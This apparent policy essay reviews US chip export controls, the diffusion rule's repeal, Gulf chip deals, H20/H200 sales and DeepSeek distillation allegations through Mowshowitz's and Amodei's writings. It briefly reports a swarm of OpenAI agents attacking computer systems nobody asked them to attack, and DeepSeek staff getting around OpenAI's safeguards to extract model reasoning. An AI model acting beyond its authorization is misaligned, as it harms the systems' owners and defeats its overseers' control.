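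China's total is also well behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they attribute much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to the export controls. Mowshowitz had warned that America would be "in deep trouble" if electricity replaced chips as the bottleneck, because China builds power plants much faster. Huawei has plenty of electricity at Horinger and still lags, so chips seem to be the bottleneck for now.

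*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. R1 was 130 days behind at release. Counting back gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

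Other measurements are less favorable. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares them across 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, as one would expect if developers had tuned their models to the public questions. In that comparison, the gap was smallest around the time of R1, so on this evidence Wildeford was right about the direction.

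None of the 2026 figures is for DeepSeek alone. Since Kimi led the open models in December 2026, DeepSeek's models were at least three months behind on Raschka's index. Raschka also points out that American companies may have had better models they hadn't released. Still, a fourteenfold or twenty-fivefold gap in computing power has come with a gap of three to ten months in models, which is much smaller than Mowshowitz's talk of a "massive" disadvantage suggests.

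Part of the explanation may be that Chinese companies rent chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), a 2026 article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, relayed a South China Morning Post estimate that this rented computing power equalled 1 million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would give China the equivalent of Amodei's "millions of chips" without smuggling. He had written as though chips had to enter China to be useful there. However, a foreign government can cut off Chinese customers' access to rented chips.

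Huawei's chips have also become more useful, at least for answering users. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training and that Huawei competes better at running finished models, where memory matters more. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Thompson had predicted something like this. Using Huawei chips to answer users also frees Nvidia chips for training.

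Chinese models might have matched or surpassed American ones if China had been able to buy any chips it wanted, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The evidence that the controls worked is therefore much stronger for chips than for models.

### Amodei changes his mind about speed

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The second was recursive self-improvement, which he had once hoped might make an American lead permanent. He wrote that it had begun in earnest that summer and "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

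He still supported the chip controls. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejected a pause because he thought authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first, and he wanted safety talks with China while "holding the line on export controls".

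The policy is the same as in January 2025, but its purpose has changed. The lead used to be a way to win, and now it is supposed to let American companies be careful. This is much closer to what Mowshowitz had wanted from the controls all along.

There may not be much room, however. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, and most of the measured gaps are well under a year. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thought a deal with China was probably necessary and that pausing first was the best way to seek one.

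Mowshowitz replied on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), going through the proposed law principle by principle. None of his ten headings is about China or chips. He was most frustrated that Amodei opens his essays with stories of AI's great potential and the assurance that everything will turn out well if everyone does their job. He complained that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

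## What became of the diffusion rule and the other proposed restrictions?

The US government kept changing the chip controls while Mowshowitz and Amodei argued about their purpose. The largest change proposed in early 2025 was the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration announced a week before it left office.

### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) is the clearest short account. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could still buy almost as many chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy essentially none, as before. All other countries, including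 India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, fell in between.

A country in the middle group could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. BIS measured chips by their computing performance, so a faster chip used up more of the allowance. According to Dean Ball's *Diffusion Confusion*, a company could buy a little under 27 million units of performance a year before its orders counted towards the national cap. He calculated that this was about 1,700 H100s, but guessed that it was only 340 to 850 of the newer B100s. Larger orders needed a licence. Four government departments would vote on each application, and a tied vote would mean refusal.

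Companies could escape the national cap by accepting security conditions. One based in a middle-group country could get up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it met standards for physical and computer security and promised not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. American cloud companies could get general permission to build almost anywhere, but one with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and the favoured countries combined. It could have put no more than 70,000 in any single middle-group country.

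The rule also covered model weights, which Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes as a first for American export controls. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times as many as V3 took. No existing model had been trained with that many. Open-weight models were exempt, and whenever someone released one above the threshold, the threshold would rise to match it.

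### Smuggling, rented chips and "a gift to China"

Ball and the Carnegie Endowment both describe how Chinese companies could get around the earlier controls. They could order chips through Singapore, set up a shell company in a country that could still import them, or rent time on them in someone else's data centre. Washington had started to deal with this in 2023 by requiring licences for chip exports to countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 got its Nvidia chips after months of talks, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. The Biden administration liked the result but couldn't negotiate like that with every country, so it wrote the terms into a general rule.

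Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) quotes Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, calling the diffusion rule "sweeping overreach". In *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule*, Finkle complained that it covered technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The think tank ITIF also opposed the rule. In *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), it granted that chips were reaching America's rivals through third countries, but thought the rule failed to target that problem.

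Microsoft, whose G42 partnership had been the model for the rule, joined the critics on 27 February. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), it argued that countries worried about their supply of American chips would turn to China, and that the rule would be "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Beijing was already telling countries that they couldn't rely on the United States, according to Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025). Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) added that limits on about 150 countries would reduce demand for American-designed chips.

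All of this depends on China having chips to sell. Biden officials had looked and found no sign that it could export many. Huawei didn't appear to have built a single data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was smuggling in foreign ones for its own use. Nvidia was selling everything it could make, so a cap on Malaysia would mostly have sent the chips elsewhere. The critics had a better case about the longer term, since a country that expects to be short of American chips in 2028 has a reason to start talking to Huawei in 2025.

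Ball, who objected for different reasons, conceded that the rule closed real gaps and might make things simpler for countries that had been negotiating one deal at a time.

Mowshowitz mainly disliked how the controls kept growing, writing that "rules beget rules." Officials had started by restricting a few chips for the Chinese military and, in under 30 months, had moved on to managing the spread of AI worldwide, without a vote in Congress. He also thought the diffusion rule would largely lock in a lead that American companies already had. But he had no alternative to offer and doubted that Washington could have taken a different course.

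### Mowshowitz on a rule he hadn't read

Mowshowitz covered the rule on 16 January in his weekly roundup, AI #99. He said he would not read the draft and relied instead on SemiAnalysis and the political scientist Henry Farrell.

Mowshowitz liked the aim of the diffusion rule, which he described as an actual attempt to stop China from getting the computing power it needs. He disliked its timing, so close to the end of Biden's term, and extras such as the human rights conditions and the quotas for individual companies. He wanted the rule to stick to security. Farrell had presented the rule as a bet on several things, including that bigger models would keep getting better and that the government could enforce the limits. Mowshowitz replied that more computing power would be an advantage in almost any future, if only for running reasoning models. But he thought Farrell had missed the best argument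 against the rule, which Microsoft made six weeks later, that it could push countries towards China or hurt allies for no good reason.

Mowshowitz agreed with SemiAnalysis that Trump would probably keep the diffusion rule. He also said that Trump loves to impose this kind of restriction and then undo it through a deal.

On 31 January, in *DeepSeek: Don't Panic*, Mowshowitz took the reports of a possible H20 ban as a strong sign that the diffusion rule would survive. His February writing adds little on this. The DeepSeek sections of AI #102 defend the export controls in general and don't mention the rule.

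### The repeal and the Gulf deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a replacement. On the same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models.

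Trump was in the Gulf that week, announcing chip deals. The UAE was to get a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's new AI company, was to get several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the diffusion rule would have allowed. Mowshowitz was wrong about the rule's survival, but his remark about restrictions and deals held up well.

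He responded a week later in *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* (KSA is the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia). He wasn't attached to the rule itself and would happily accept a better way to keep both the chips and their use out of Chinese hands. He allowed that the Gulf agreements might even be one if their security terms were strict enough, but nobody had published the terms.

The public statements of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, alarmed Mowshowitz. Sacks had suggested that checking for smuggling was easy, because an inspector could visit a data centre and count the server racks. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone could swap the chips for dummies. He asked OpenAI's o3 model what share of the chips at a G42 site would go missing under that kind of inspection, and it estimated 5% to 50%. G42 was due to get about a fifth of the UAE's chips, so he put the loss at 1% to 10%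 of the total even if nobody stole any of the rest. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, but his main concern didn't depend on it. He was more worried about Chinese companies using the chips remotely, which counting racks wouldn't detect.

He and Sacks also disagreed about what it means to win. Sacks counted a foreign company running on American chips as a gain for America. Mowshowitz cared about who could use the chips, and about market share only as an Nvidia shareholder. He argued that America and China were both making as many AI chips as they could, so each chip Huawei shipped to the Gulf would be one fewer in China. SemiAnalysis defended the deals, citing the Gulf's money, its electricity and the value of tying it to American technology. Mowshowitz thought those were the right things to weigh, but asked whether the same data centres could be built in America. He admitted that geopolitics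 wasn't his specialty and that he might be underrating the two Gulf countries as allies.

The chips took a while to arrive. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* explains that older Biden-era rules still required government approval for the sales. The Commerce Department approved them in November 2025, allowing G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argued that writing down security standards for such sales would encourage other emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. The Biden administration had hoped the diffusion rule would do much the same.

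### From the H20 to rented chips

In his January essay, Amodei had called for a ban on the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. Mowshowitz saw the H20 as the latest case of Nvidia obeying the letter of the controls while violating their spirit as far as it could. He wrote in AI #99 that Nvidia would probably have faced less pressure for rules like the diffusion rule if it had acted as though it were on America's side. Ball thought it unfair to blame Nvidia for selling chips that complied with a badly drafted law. Both views can be right, since Nvidia broke no rule by designing the H20, but officials could easily see that it was designing around the rules.

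On 31 January Mowshowitz added, "I'm not sure I'd try that with Trump." His warning seemed sound for a few months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. But the ban, which Amodei had wanted, lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the company would hand over 15% of the revenue.

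By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter to October. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which does arithmetic about seven times as fast as the H20, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, the department would consider applications case by case, require testing in the United States, and limit sales to China to half of what Nvidia sold at home. The H200 is well above the limits that the Biden administration set in 2022, so allowing its sale was a much bigger retreat than dropping the diffusion rule had been, since the ban on direct sales to China had stayed in place then.

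On the day of Trump's H200 announcement, the Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 6,400 chips. Prosecutors find only some of the smuggling, but even ten times as many chips would be consistent with Mowshowitz's view that smugglers can't move millions of them.

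Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of an estimated million H100s abroad in 2026, more than 150 times the amount in that smuggling case. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to such data centres.

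A year and a half after dropping the diffusion rule, the US government returned to one of the problems the rule was meant to solve. The new rule is narrower, because it concerns data centres with Chinese customers and doesn't cap chip exports to whole countries. That is closer to what ITIF had asked for and to the security-only rule Mowshowitz wanted. It is too early to know how well BIS can enforce the new rule. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

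### Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, responded to R1 with the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have banned exports of AI technology to China and imports of AI technology from China, along with American research and investment in Chinese AI.

Mowshowitz couldn't see how imports and exports could both be a problem. He wrote in AI #102 that if China wanted to give its models away, Americans should queue up to download them. The bill set no minimum for a model's size, cost or ability, so it would have covered trivial programs as well as dangerous ones. By his reading, someone who downloaded R1 could plausibly face 20 years in prison.

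He also saw some irony in Hawley's bill, which really would have banned a good deal of open-source AI. Opponents had said the same of SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. That bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. "Don't say I didn't warn you," Mowshowitz wrote, arguing that by rejecting a careful bill while a reasonable debate was still possible, people had made room for much worse ones.

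The link between SB 1047's failure and Hawley's bill is rather weak. Hawley was worried about China, and a California law on safety plans would have given him no reason to drop his bill. His bill also did not replace SB 1047, since it never came to a vote. California passed a milder safety law, SB 53, in September 2025. Mowshowitz's broader point, that frightened politicians write bad bills, does not depend on SB 1047.

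### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models by training on their outputs, which OpenAI's terms of use prohibit. Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" of this. Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice to run the Commerce Department, said the Chinese had broken in and stolen American intellectual property. The investor Vinod Khosla reported that R1 made the same mistakes as o1.

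Mowshowitz found the complaint very funny, coming from OpenAI. He thought DeepSeek had probably broken the terms of use but had almost certainly not stolen anything in the sense Lutnick meant. Khosla's evidence didn't impress him, because similar models trained by similar methods often make similar mistakes. DeepSeek had published its methods, and V3 was in his view definitely not a distillation. R1 was a "fast follow" because OpenAI had shown that a reasoning model was possible, and DeepSeek then worked out how to make one. He didn't think anyone could prevent that.

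One practical reason to believe Mowshowitz about R1 is that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which is the part a copier would most want. But he relied heavily on DeepSeek's own account, so some doubt remains. In the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs to V3's basic training data but acknowledged that the web pages they had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

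In April 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and used its models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI's account is the most direct evidence about the period when DeepSeek was making R1. But OpenAI is a competitor and hasn't published the underlying records, and its account doesn't show how much R1 gained from distillation.

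The later allegations are better documented but concern other models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for a little over 150,000 of those exchanges, or about 1%. Because the exchanges were with Anthropic's model, they can't show that R1 was copied from OpenAI's.

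On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. The accusation, made 20 months after R1 came out, concerns a practice across the industry and doesn't settle how DeepSeek trained R1. But it makes Mowshowitz's lack of concern about distillation harder to share, since Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason America's lead had shrunk. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.
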